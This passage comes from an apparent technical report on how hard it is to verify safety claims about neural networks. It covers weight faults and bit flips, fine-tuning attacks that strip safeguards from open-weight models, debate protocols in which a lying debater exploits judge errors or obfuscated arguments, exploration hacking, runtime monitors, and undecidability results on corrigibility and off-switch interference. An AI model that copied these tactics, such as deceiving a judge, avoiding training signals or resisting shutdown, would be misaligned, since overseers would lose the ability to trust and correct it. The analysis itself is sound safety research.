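Robust training chooses a network's weights once, and the other claims so far treated them as fixed, but stored weights can change after training. Radiation or an attacker can flip bits in memory, analog chips hold each weight only approximately, rounding shifts every weight at once, and anyone who downloads a model can train it further. A safety claim about such changes requires the output to be acceptable for every allowed setting of the weights θ and every allowed input x. Its prefix, ∀θ ∀x, is a single block, as in ordinary robustness, but the claim can be much harder to decide.

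A chain of two weights with no activation function shows why:

y = θ2·θ1·x.

Suppose both weights should be 1 and each may be off by 10%. At x = 1, the output y = θ1θ2x ranges from 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so the claim that it never exceeds 1.2 is false when θ1 = θ2 = 1.1. If only x is unknown, y is a linear function of x, and linear programming can check any such claim. If both weights are unknown, the constraint contains their product, which isn't linear, so linear programming can't be applied directly. Each further layer adds another factor, and with ten such weights the output at x = 1 ranges from 0.35 to 2.59.

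### Faults within a tolerance

In his 2026 preprint, Wurm distinguishes a stored weight from the connections that read it. A convolutional layer stores each weight once and uses it at many positions in an image, so one fault affects all of them. His fault problem is to decide whether some θ within the given tolerances and some allowed x lead to a bad output. He proves that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks whose nodes all compute the identity function. With exact weights, the same question about these networks is in P. The opposite claim, that no fault within tolerance leads to a bad output, is ∀ℝ-complete for ReLU networks. (∀ℝ consists of the problems whose no-answers form an ∃ℝ problem.)

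Membership in ∃ℝ is straightforward, because each node contributes one polynomial equation in the unknown weights and node values. For hardness, Wurm starts from systems of equations of the forms a + b = c and a·b = 1, with each variable confined to a short interval between ½ and 2. Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth showed in 2020 that deciding whether such a system has a solution is ∃ℝ-complete. Take the system a + a = b, a·b = 1. The network has a single input, fixed at 1, and the translation works as follows:

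1. For each variable, add a weight between the input and a new node, so that the node's value equals the weight. The weight's tolerance is the variable's interval, say 0.65 to 0.75 for a and 1.35 to 1.45 for b.
2. For a + a = b, require that a bad output satisfy this equation between the node values.
3. For a·b = 1, add a weight q with the same range as b and use it twice: from the input to a node o, so that o = q, and from node a to a node m, so that m = q·a. A bad output must also satisfy o = b and m = 1.

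A fault produces a bad output exactly when it solves the system. The only such fault here has a = 1/√2 and b = q = √2. These numbers have infinitely many digits, so nobody can write the fault out as a certificate. Guessing an on-off pattern doesn't help either, because the remaining equations aren't linear.

For the safety claim, Wurm adds up the absolute differences between the two sides of each equation, computing each difference with two ReLUs, as in the example network N. The sum is above 0 for every fault if and only if the system has no solution.

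For any fixed power c, the problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if every tolerance is at most 1/P^c, where P is the number of weights. More precise hardware therefore doesn't make the exact question easier in the worst case. Soltanalian's theorem about random noise doesn't cover this case, because in that theorem the noise is already fixed when the verifier starts.

The proof needs the weight q to be used twice, and Wurm leaves open whether the problem is as hard when every weight has its own tolerance and is used by only one connection. The case of a single faulty weight is also open. Wurm says that every node value is then affine in that weight, but this fails if successive layers share it, since the chain with θ1 = θ2 = θ computes θ²x. If only one connection uses the weight and the input is fixed, the weight can be treated as one more input, and ordinary verifiers apply.

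The theorem also depends on exact thresholds. If the inputs are bounded and a fault violates the claim by some stated margin, rounding the fault's weights to enough digits preserves the violation, and the number of digits needed is polynomial in the size of the question. The problem is therefore in NP if the verifier may err within a small margin, as with smooth activations.

### What a verifier can still prove

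Many complete verifiers encode a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program, with a binary variable for each ReLU and linear constraints for everything else. Deciding whether such a program has a solution is in NP. An exact encoding of polynomial size for the fault problem would therefore put ∃ℝ inside NP, so none exists unless ∃ℝ = NP. Exact algorithms for polynomial systems exist but are far too slow for networks of useful size. In practice, this leaves bounds that are sound but may fail to prove a true claim.

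Suppose a network computes z = θ1x − θ2θ1x, with the same 10% tolerances. At x = 1, z equals θ1(1 − θ2) and lies between −0.11 and 0.11. Interval bounds treat the two terms separately and give −0.31 to 0.29. Splitting the weight ranges tightens these bounds but never proves the true claim z ≤ 0.11. z reaches 0.11 at θ1 = 1.1, θ2 = 0.9, and if θ1 can vary by w in the piece that contains this point, the upper bound there is at least 0.11 + 0.9w. Unlike splitting on ReLUs, which eventually finishes, splitting a range of real weights can go on forever.

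Faults in digital memory are easier to handle because each weight has finitely many possible values. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, which is sound and complete for networks with rounded weights. It first propagates ranges for the weights, then passes undecided cases to a mixed-integer solver. This is consistent with Wurm's theorem, because one can guess which bits flip and then ask an ordinary question about inputs.

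A bit flip can be a large change, however. If an 8-bit memory stores the weight 1 as the integer 64, flipping the top bit gives −64, which stands for −1. The chain's output at x = 1 then falls from 1 to −1, and a proof for 10% tolerances doesn't cover a weight change this large.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelStar, a method for small weight changes that is now part of the verifier NNV. If the input is fixed and only one layer's weights vary, that layer's outputs depend linearly on the weights, and ModelStar computes the exact set of possible outputs. If several layers vary, the set it computes is somewhat too large.

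One experiment with ModelStar varied the weights of one layer at a time in a classifier of handwritten digits with five hidden layers. Each weight could shift by up to 0.2% of the layer's weight range, which is about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. ModelStar proved that no such change would alter the classification of 69 out of 100 images, and left the other 31 undecided. An earlier method proved this for 13. The experiment didn't cover rounding every layer at once, as real 8-bit storage does, and ModelStar doesn't model the rounded arithmetic of the running network. It also slows down when wide layers or several layers vary, and NNV doesn't yet support attention layers.

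*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) relates the smallest weight change that can alter a prediction to the prediction's margin and a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights.

### Safeguards that should survive fine-tuning

A developer who publishes a model's weights may claim that its safeguards survive *fine-tuning*, which is further training on new data. The claim should be that the model still lacks the dangerous ability after every fine-tuning run up to a stated size. Without the size limit the claim is false, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could train a new model from scratch. A single run within the limit that gives the model the ability refutes the claim, and anyone with the weights and the same resources can repeat that run.

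Some guarantees cover all weights within a given distance of the released weights. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) bounds how much safety can degrade in that region, assuming a limit on how fast the safety loss changes there. This could help a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers and can enforce the distance, but an attacker who has the weights can move them further.

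*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to the weights and bounds how fast the average benchmark score of noisy copies can fall as the weights move. If that average is 0.9 under noise of standard deviation σ, the weights must move a Euclidean distance of at least 1.28σ before the average can fall to 0.5. In a model with seven billion weights, a typical noise vector has length 84,000σ, so the guarantee covers only movements about 65,000 times shorter than the noise the model already tolerates. It also applies to the average score of noisy copies of a fine-tuned model, not to the fine-tuned model's own score.

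If a model's safety survives random noise in its weights, that is also only weak evidence that it will survive fine-tuning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes earlier work which found that random changes leave safety intact within a region around the weights, called the "safety basin", and that fine-tuning moves the weights out of this region. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on an unrelated task may start in directions that don't affect safety but doesn't stay in them. The chain behaves similarly. At θ1 = 1 and θ2 = 0, changing θ1 alone doesn't affect the output, but it does once θ2 has moved to 0.1.

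Another proposal is to certify that a model contains no harmful information when it is released. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this can't guarantee that a harmful ability will be slow to return. They construct a case where both of their measures of harmful information are zero, yet the ability returns after one gradient step.

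Weights that compute the same function can respond very differently to training. The chain computes y = x both for weights (1, 1) and for weights (100, 0.01). At x = 1, a small gradient step moves the output in proportion to θ1² + θ2², which is 2 for the first pair and about 10,000 for the second. An attacker with the weights can switch from the first pair to the second before training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a certificate must constrain the attack's dynamics as well as the released model's information content.

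Current evidence therefore comes from attacks. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than were used in the earlier studies it compares. This supports a claim about the attacks tried, but not about every attack within that budget. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight language models against nine kinds of tampering, because earlier studies were hard to compare when they used different attacks and measures.

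Other defences have done worse. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for removing hazardous knowledge. Also according to the framework, nobody has demonstrated verifiable mathematical bounds on frontier models. ModelStar's results are consistent with that, since they cover only one layer of a small digit classifier.

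### Repair, watermarks and minimal networks

A *repair* changes at most k weights of a faulty network so that every allowed input gives an acceptable output. The claim that a repair exists has the form ∃∀. Wurm shows that deciding whether one exists is in Σ2P if the new weights come from a finite grid, and in ∃∀ℝ if they can be any real numbers. The class ∃∀ℝ is one quantifier alternation above ∃ℝ. He conjectures that both problems are complete for their classes.

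The distinction matters because repair tools often search over real numbers and then round. Suppose both weights of the chain are 1.1, so the output at x = 1 is 1.21, but it must lie between 1.15 and 1.2. Changing one weight to 1.07 repairs the chain, since 1.07 × 1.1 = 1.177. If the memory can hold only multiples of 0.1, rounding turns 1.07 back into 1.1, and the output returns to 1.21. Changing only one weight to another multiple of 0.1 doesn't work, but changing the two weights to 1.2 and 1.0 does. A proof about the repaired network must therefore use the rounded weights.

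A *watermark* lets a model's owner recognise stolen copies by their answers to secret key inputs. Wurm asks whether some network with at most s nodes agrees with the original on every input in the normal operating region but answers at least one key input differently. This problem is in Σ2P if the new network's weights have polynomially many digits.

The definition makes removal easy unless s is small. The operating region is defined by linear inequalities and the keys lie outside it, so each key violates some inequality a·x ≤ b. Adding a large multiple of ReLU(a·x − b) to the output changes the answer at that key without changing any output inside the region. The change adds about one node per layer. This removal is weak, though, since an owner who checks a hundred keys would still recognise a copy that gets one wrong.

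In Wurm's 2024 definition, a network N is minimal if every network with fewer nodes gives a different output on some input. This claim has the form ∀N′ ∃x and is in Π2P, the class that Wurm's table of results lists for *minimisation*. But the table gives the prefix as ∃N′ ∀x, which belongs to the opposite claim, that some smaller network computes the same function. That claim is in Σ2P. As with watermarks, the proof requires the smaller network's weights to have polynomially many digits.

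Deleting nodes one at a time isn't enough to test whether a network is minimal. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, and removing either ReLU changes the function, but a single identity node also computes x. It is not known whether deciding minimality is Π2P-complete, but *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that finding the smallest architecture is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

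The table below gives the results for ReLU networks. The entries for faults on a grid follow from guessing the weights and then applying the earlier results about inputs.

| Claim | Prefix | Weights from a finite grid | Real-valued weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some fault causes a violation | ∃θ ∃x | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| No fault causes a violation | ∀θ ∀x | coNP-complete | ∀ℝ-complete |
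| A repair exists | ∃θ ∀x | in Σ2P | in ∃∀ℝ |
| The watermark can be removed | ∃N′ ∀x | in Σ2P | open whether in Σ2P |
| The network is minimal | ∀N′ ∃x | in Π2P | open whether in Π2P |

*The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives exact classifications for a related problem, that of deciding whether a given list of numbers can be used to build a network that meets a target with a limited number of neurons. If the network must agree with a Boolean circuit on every Boolean input, the problem is Σ2P-complete even with four neurons. If it must agree with a given ReLU network on every real input, the quantifier prefix is still ∃∀, but for any fixed number of neurons the problem drops to DP, the class of problems that combine one NP condition with one coNP condition.

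This is because a polynomial number of test inputs is enough to distinguish any two candidates that compute different functions, so all candidates that pass the tests compute the same function. The remaining checks are that some candidate passes, an NP condition, and that no passing candidate differs from the target on any other input, a coNP condition. The result holds only for networks built from the supplied numbers, so it doesn't give a short test for arbitrary repairs.

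## Checking alternating claims with provers and debaters

Many of the claims in the previous sections have no short certificate. A regulator who can't do the computation could ask a stronger party, such as the developer or a powerful AI system, but that party may lie. Complexity theorists have shown that the regulator can still get reliable answers by asking one prover random questions or by letting two provers argue against each other.

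### One prover and random questions

An *interactive proof* is an exchange of messages between a prover with unlimited computing power and a checker that runs in polynomial time and uses random numbers. (The literature calls the checker a verifier, but this report uses that word for a program that proves claims about networks.) Under the usual definition, given in lecture notes from MIT, the checker accepts a true statement with probability at least 2/3 if the prover follows the rules, and accepts a false statement with probability at most 1/3 whatever the prover does. Repeating the exchange and taking the majority result makes both kinds of error as rare as desired.

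Such a conversation can show that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Take

(a ∨ b) ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬b.

To turn it into a polynomial, replace ¬a with 1 − a, "and" with multiplication, and a ∨ b with a + b − ab:

g(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a)(1 − b).

When a and b are 0 or 1, g is 1 if they satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. The sum of g over the four assignments is therefore the number that satisfy the formula, which the prover claims is 0. The *sum-check protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1990, lets the checker test this claim by evaluating g at one point. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so two numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of 101.

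1. The prover sends a polynomial s1(a) that should equal g(a, 0) + g(a, 1). The correct one is a − a². The checker confirms that s1(0) + s1(1) = 0 and picks a random value for a, say 5. Since s1(5) = −20, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = −20.
2. The prover sends s2(b), which should equal g(5, b). The correct one is −16b² + 36b − 20. The checker confirms that s2(0) + s2(1) = −20 and picks a random value for b, say 7.
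3. The checker calculates s2(7) = −552 and g(5, 7) = (−23)(−4)(−6) = −552. The two agree, so it accepts.

Suppose a prover makes the same claim about (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬b, which a = 1, b = 0 satisfies. The correct first polynomial is a, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so the checker would reject it. The prover has to send a false one instead, such as a − a². Katz's *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* starts from the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 therefore agree on at most two of the 101 possible values. At a = 5 the false polynomial gives −20 and the correct one gives 5, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. In the last step the checker computes the true value itself, so it catches any claim that is still false. The probability that a false claim leads to a true one is at most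 2/101 in each round, or about 4% over both rounds.

The prime must exceed the number of assignments, because otherwise a nonzero count could equal 0 modulo the prime, as a count of 101 does modulo 101. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, a prime this large makes the chance that the verifier accepts a false count less than one in 10^25.

Universal claims about ReLU networks are in coNP, so each one translates into the claim that a particular formula has no satisfying assignment. The checker can then confirm it in polynomial time, even if the claim has no short written proof. But the prover has to add up exponentially many terms (a #P problem, as in the section on probabilities), and a developer who can't do that can't convince the checker even if the claim is true.

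The record of the conversation is also weak evidence for anyone who wasn't there, because a prover who knew in advance that the checker would choose a = 5 could have sent a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at 5. A regulator therefore has to take part or trust whoever chose the random numbers.

In 1992 Shamir extended the method to alternating quantifiers. Over the values 0 and 1, "for every" becomes a product of two terms, and "there exists" becomes one minus a product. Extra rounds keep the polynomials' degrees low. One prover can thus convince the checker of any true claim in PSPACE, whatever its quantifier prefix. However, according to MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026), the prover in Shamir's protocol needs at least 2^(S·log T) steps for a computation that runs for T steps and uses S units of memory.

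### Two debaters

Sum-check fails when the condition at the end is a person's judgement. The checker needs the value of g at a = 5, but a person who can say whether a paragraph is acceptable has no answer for the case where "yes" is replaced by 5. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest that avoids this problem, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a human judge decides who wins. The aim is to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly.

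Call the debaters Alice and Bob, and let Alice defend the claim

∃x1 ∀x2: N(x1, x2) ≤ 0.3,

where N(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2| and both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5. Alice chooses x1 and Bob chooses x2. She plays 0.25, he replies 0.5, and the judge computes 0.25, so Alice wins. If she had played 0.1, his 0.5 would have given 0.4 and she would have lost. With a limit of 0.2 the claim is false, and Bob has a winning reply to every move. To debate the claim ∀x2 ∃x1, Bob moves first and Alice replies. In each case the judge runs the network once.

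Each move in a debate supplies the object for one quantifier block, and Irving and colleagues use this to match debates to levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Debates with one move correspond to NP, those with two moves to Σ2P, and those with n moves to the nth level. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE.

Their example of a long debate concerns how many primes there are below some number. Suppose Alice says that there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are 6. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, Bob picks a half that she has miscounted, and they repeat this until one number is left:

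| Range | True count | Alice's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge checks that Alice's figures add up at each step and then that 15 = 3 × 5. For n-bit numbers, the debate takes n rounds, although there are 2^n numbers to count. The same game could determine how many inputs on a grid violate a claim about a network, and the judge would run the network on one input.

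### What optimal play assumes

These results assume that both debaters play as well as possible. Suppose the limit on N is 0.2, Alice plays 0.25 and Bob replies 0.3. The output is 0.05, so Alice wins a debate about a false claim. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a forum post, makes the assumption explicit. It counts a training method as reaching a complexity class if people who know that the model is optimal could trust its answers, even if they couldn't verify them.

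A commenter on the post objected that no one can build such a model if physical machines can't solve problems outside P. In that case, arguments about optimal debaters don't apply to the debaters people actually train. Another commenter replied that results about the ideal limit are still useful, just as it is reassuring to know that a learning algorithm would find the best policy with unlimited data. Such results are a reason to prefer debate to a method that fails even in the limit, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular debate.

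Training might also miss winning moves because the debaters avoid them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls this problem exploration hacking and includes a solution to it among its assumptions.

Even a capable debater may be unable to find a winning move. Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim fails in the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that proves the number composite without revealing a factor, so he knows that one of Alice's claims is false. To win, he has to say which, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that. Barnes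 reported in 2020 that arguments of this kind had also come up in debate experiments with people.

The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues would cause the same trouble in a debate about robustness. Alice could claim that a network is robust in each of many regions, and no efficient opponent without the secret key could find an input that refutes her.

### When the judge makes mistakes

In the theory, the judge is a fixed polynomial-time test, and optimal play gives the right answer *according to that test*. If a judge wrongly accepted every pair with x1 = 0, Alice could win the debate about N by playing 0, whatever the limit. Stronger debaters make this problem worse because they are better at finding the judge's errors.

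Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the judge was a neural network that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They chose their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, which approximates optimal play. Given six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to one digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, where a win required beating all nine possible lies. The figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit. The successful lies were concentrated on a few confusions, such as passing off a 4 as a 9.

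Human judges have weaknesses, such as a tendency to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and training them. They also argue that the judge stops being the limiting factor above some level of competence, but they don't estimate that level.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) drop the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. They consider tasks that a person could check by following a procedure of T steps, some of which call for human judgement. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the sixty-leaf proof about ten copies of the three-input sum, described earlier, the judge would check only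 one leaf.

If human judgement is deterministic, the number of judgements needed is a constant that doesn't depend on T. The honest side needs only slightly more than T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that:

- a written argument of T steps exists, and a person reading all of it would judge it correctly;
- the debaters can predict human judgement accurately on every step;
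- the judge can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other.

The last assumption is unnecessary if the procedure uses little memory.

Human judgement also varies from person to person, so in the second version of the protocol Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes at each step. If Bob challenges a step, the judge asks many people and compares the result with her number. The theorem then requires the procedure to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that shifting every such probability by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. The number of judgements grows like K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. With the constants in the printed protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis might reduce that number.

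Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge has to read. If a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, or about 33 for a billion gates. Thirty of them identify the gate that Bob disputes, and the other three are its output and two inputs. For harder problems in PSPACE, the bound is a constant multiple of log n, where n is the input length. The paper's statement that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity" is too strong, because 20 is the lower bound. By the paper's formula, a debate whose judge needs n² gates would take 43. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

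Doubly-efficient debate reduces the computation needed to check a written proof, but Alice still has to write the proof out, so it doesn't help with a universal claim whose shortest proof is exponentially long.

A single prover can sometimes replace two debaters. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. Their single-prover protocols work with human judgement if the result is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same when a small fraction ε of the judgements change. The most efficient version needs roughly 1/ε judgements. Without robustness, no such protocol exists in general. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 10,000 clauses are, and one is bad. A checker who reads 100 random clauses misses the bad one 99% of the time, but an opposing debater who has found it can point to it.

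### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen subclaim, and a human judges the last one. Alice is rewarded in proportion to Bob's errors, but only if she gets their direction right.

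Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of a composite number into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob answers that exactly one of the ten claims is false and gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. He therefore assigns probability 0 to the number being prime, which is correct. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't tell which of his 90% estimates is wrong, and on average she gains nothing.

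By the main theorem, an honest Alice is sure of a positive expected reward against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is *ρ-stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Against a dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low, whether or not her argument is stable. Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that grows like 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is about a billion for q = 10. The proof constructs Bob with an algorithm that needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him. The guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions, and the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

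The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.

Stability is a serious restriction for the claims in this field. A majority vote in which two thirds of the studies agree is 4-stable, however many studies there are. A proof by cases fails if any case fails, so with ten cases ρ is 10, the worst possible value. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds, which for such proofs shrinks as fast as the number of leaves grows, so the protocol has no advantage over reading the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to machine-checked proofs and using debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The claim that a network is robust for every input is mathematical, while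 debate might suit a judgement about a large body of red-teaming results.

### Uses on real networks

Applications to real networks have so far checked computations, and none has established a safety property. *SafetyNets* (2017) uses sum-check to let a customer confirm that an untrusted cloud service ran a neural network correctly. *zkDL* (2023) does the same for training, with a *zero-knowledge* proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Both kinds of proof work equally well for dangerous and safe networks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains a weak model to decide whether a piece of code meets its specification by questioning stronger models. The experiment with handwritten digits used a network as the judge, but the debates were about the images rather than about a network.

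These tools could be combined with the proof trees that neural network verifiers can produce. Checking such a tree is an explicit computation, so a developer could in principle prove to a regulator that the check succeeds, and therefore that the robustness claim holds, without revealing the network's weights. The developer would still need a verifier that can finish the tree, so this would work only for networks small enough for verifiers to handle.

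## Unbounded claims, impossibility theorems and the replies to them

Most claims so far concerned a network of fixed size that runs for a fixed number of steps. An agent that accepts messages of any length and runs until someone stops it has neither limit. Some questions about such agents are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every agent, and several recent papers conclude that nobody can certify the safety of advanced AI. Most of their theorems concern every possible system, but a developer needs to certify only one and can choose which one to build.

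### Safety, liveness and runtime monitors

In the theory of programs, "safety" has a narrower meaning than elsewhere. A run that violates a *safety property*, such as "the agent never deletes the archive", does so at a particular step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. No finite part of a run can violate a *liveness property*, such as "the agent eventually answers every request", because some continuation would still satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of single runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

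In the following table, t stands for a step of the run and has no upper limit:

| Claim | Prefix | What a finite record of the run can show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes the archive | ∀t | that the claim is false |
| The agent finishes this task | ∃t | that the claim is true |
| The agent answers every request | ∀ request ∃t | neither, if requests keep arriving |

A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches a run as it happens. It can detect a violation of a safety property at the step where it occurs, if it sees the event and can recognise it. It can't confirm that the property will hold for the rest of the run. It also can't detect a violation of a liveness property such as "every request eventually gets an answer", because the answer may still come. Adding a deadline, as in "every request gets an answer within ten seconds", turns the liveness property into a safety property.

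To prevent a violation, the monitor has to check each action before the agent carries it out. Even that can be too late in the earlier system with s′ = 1.2s + u + w, where a state can be within the limit of 2 when the controller can no longer keep it there. The monitor therefore has to check the invariant |s| ≤ 1 instead.

### No checker for every program

No checker can decide, for every program, whether the program ever deletes the archive. Given any program M with no access to the archive, one could write a new program that runs M and deletes the archive once M stops. A correct answer about the new program would reveal whether M ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every M. If such a decider existed, one could write a program that runs the decider on that program's own code and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts.

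Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof uses a program that, on any input y, first runs M and then computes q(y), where q is a function with the property. This program has the property if M stops, and never gives an output if M doesn't stop. If a program without outputs lacks the property, a checker for the property would therefore decide whether M stops. If such a program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

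These theorems show that no single checker is right about every program. Each program still has a checker that is right about it, either the one that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe".

A checker that always gives the same answer provides no evidence that a system is safe, so it is more useful to ask whether a proof of safety exists. For any formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can check, some program never stops even though the theory contains no proof of this. Otherwise, one could decide whether any program stops by running it while searching for a proof that it doesn't, which is impossible. So for every such theory, some safe programs have no proof of safety in it. But this doesn't show that a given AI system is among them, and a stronger theory may contain the missing proof.

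Physical computers also have finite memory. A closed deterministic machine with m bits of memory returns to an earlier state within 2^m steps, so an exhaustive search could in principle determine everything it will ever do. Given a short description of the machine, this problem is PSPACE-complete. Undecidability therefore arises from idealising the machine as having unlimited memory, and for real machines the obstacle is the amount of computation the search would need.

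### Undecidability results for AI systems

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies the halting argument to *corrigibility*. A corrigible system shuts down on request, doesn't interfere with its off switch, and creates only successors that behave the same way. For one agent in one environment, the ∀ claim is that no violation occurs at any step for any random outcome. Nayebi proves that no algorithm decides this claim for every pair of agent and environment, and concludes that no general-purpose filter, proof system or sandbox can do so. This conclusion is sound because it concerns all pairs and doesn't rule out certifying a particular one.

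He extends the result to checkers that can consult an oversight protocol such as debate. His corollary places the set of unsafe pairs at a level of the arithmetical hierarchy (like the polynomial hierarchy, but with unbounded quantifiers) whose formulas begin with ∀. If a finite run is enough to expose an unsafe pair, they should begin with ∃. The mistake doesn't affect the undecidability result.

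Nayebi states that, for a limited number of steps, a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. This is unlikely to be true as stated, because it would put NP inside BPP. Suppose the environment shows the agent 100 random truth values, and the agent disables its off switch if they satisfy a given formula. The probability of a violation is zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If exactly one assignment satisfies it, the probability is 2^(−100), which no feasible number of simulated runs would reveal. Sampling can support the weaker claim that the probability of a violation within the time limit is below some stated ε, which takes about 3/ε runs without a failure.

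Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. For a fixed system, he combines Rice's theorem with Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. He applies this to a claim about every finite hardware configuration, where ∀ ranges over machines with no upper limit on size. He grants that an exhaustive search settles the claim for any one configuration, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to a particular machine.

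For self-modifying systems, he considers an update rule that turns each program into its successor, and a property P such as "gives an answer to every input". Under some conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor agree on P (both have it or both lack it). He infers that no algorithm can predict whether a program *already known* to have P will pass it on.

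That inference fails on his own example, in which every program's successor answers at most one input, the number 0. No successor has P, so the correct prediction is always "no". The theorem's hard cases are programs whose present status is unknown. The slogan about systems that have stopped changing is also too strong. If each update adds 1 to every output, the behaviour never stops changing, but if the first program answers every input, so does every successor. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply when the system is limited to a small, fixed set of updates, though he counts this limit as a loss of capability.

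### A trilemma, complexity of data, and the "Alignment Trap"

Three other papers rest wholly or partly on different arguments. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, claims that no verifier can be sound, complete and *tractable* (running in time polynomial in the size of the network). The claim to verify has the form ∀x, and the theorem ranges over a whole class of networks. The first half of the argument is the familiar hardness result that, for ReLU networks, no sound and complete verifier is tractable unless P = NP. Agarwal notes that this half is the relevant one for deployed language models, because their fixed context windows and finite precision put them outside the scope of Rice's theorem.

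The second half is meant to show, with no assumption about P and NP, that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. The argument is that a tractable verifier can query only finitely many inputs, and a good system and a bad one may agree on all of them. This is correct for testers who see only outputs, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the network itself. In her example, a classifier outputs 1 when x exceeds a parameter θ, and it is acceptable if θ ≤ 0.05. Queries outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06, but reading θ can. A valid proof of the second half would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a sound, complete and tractable verifier for ReLU networks exists.

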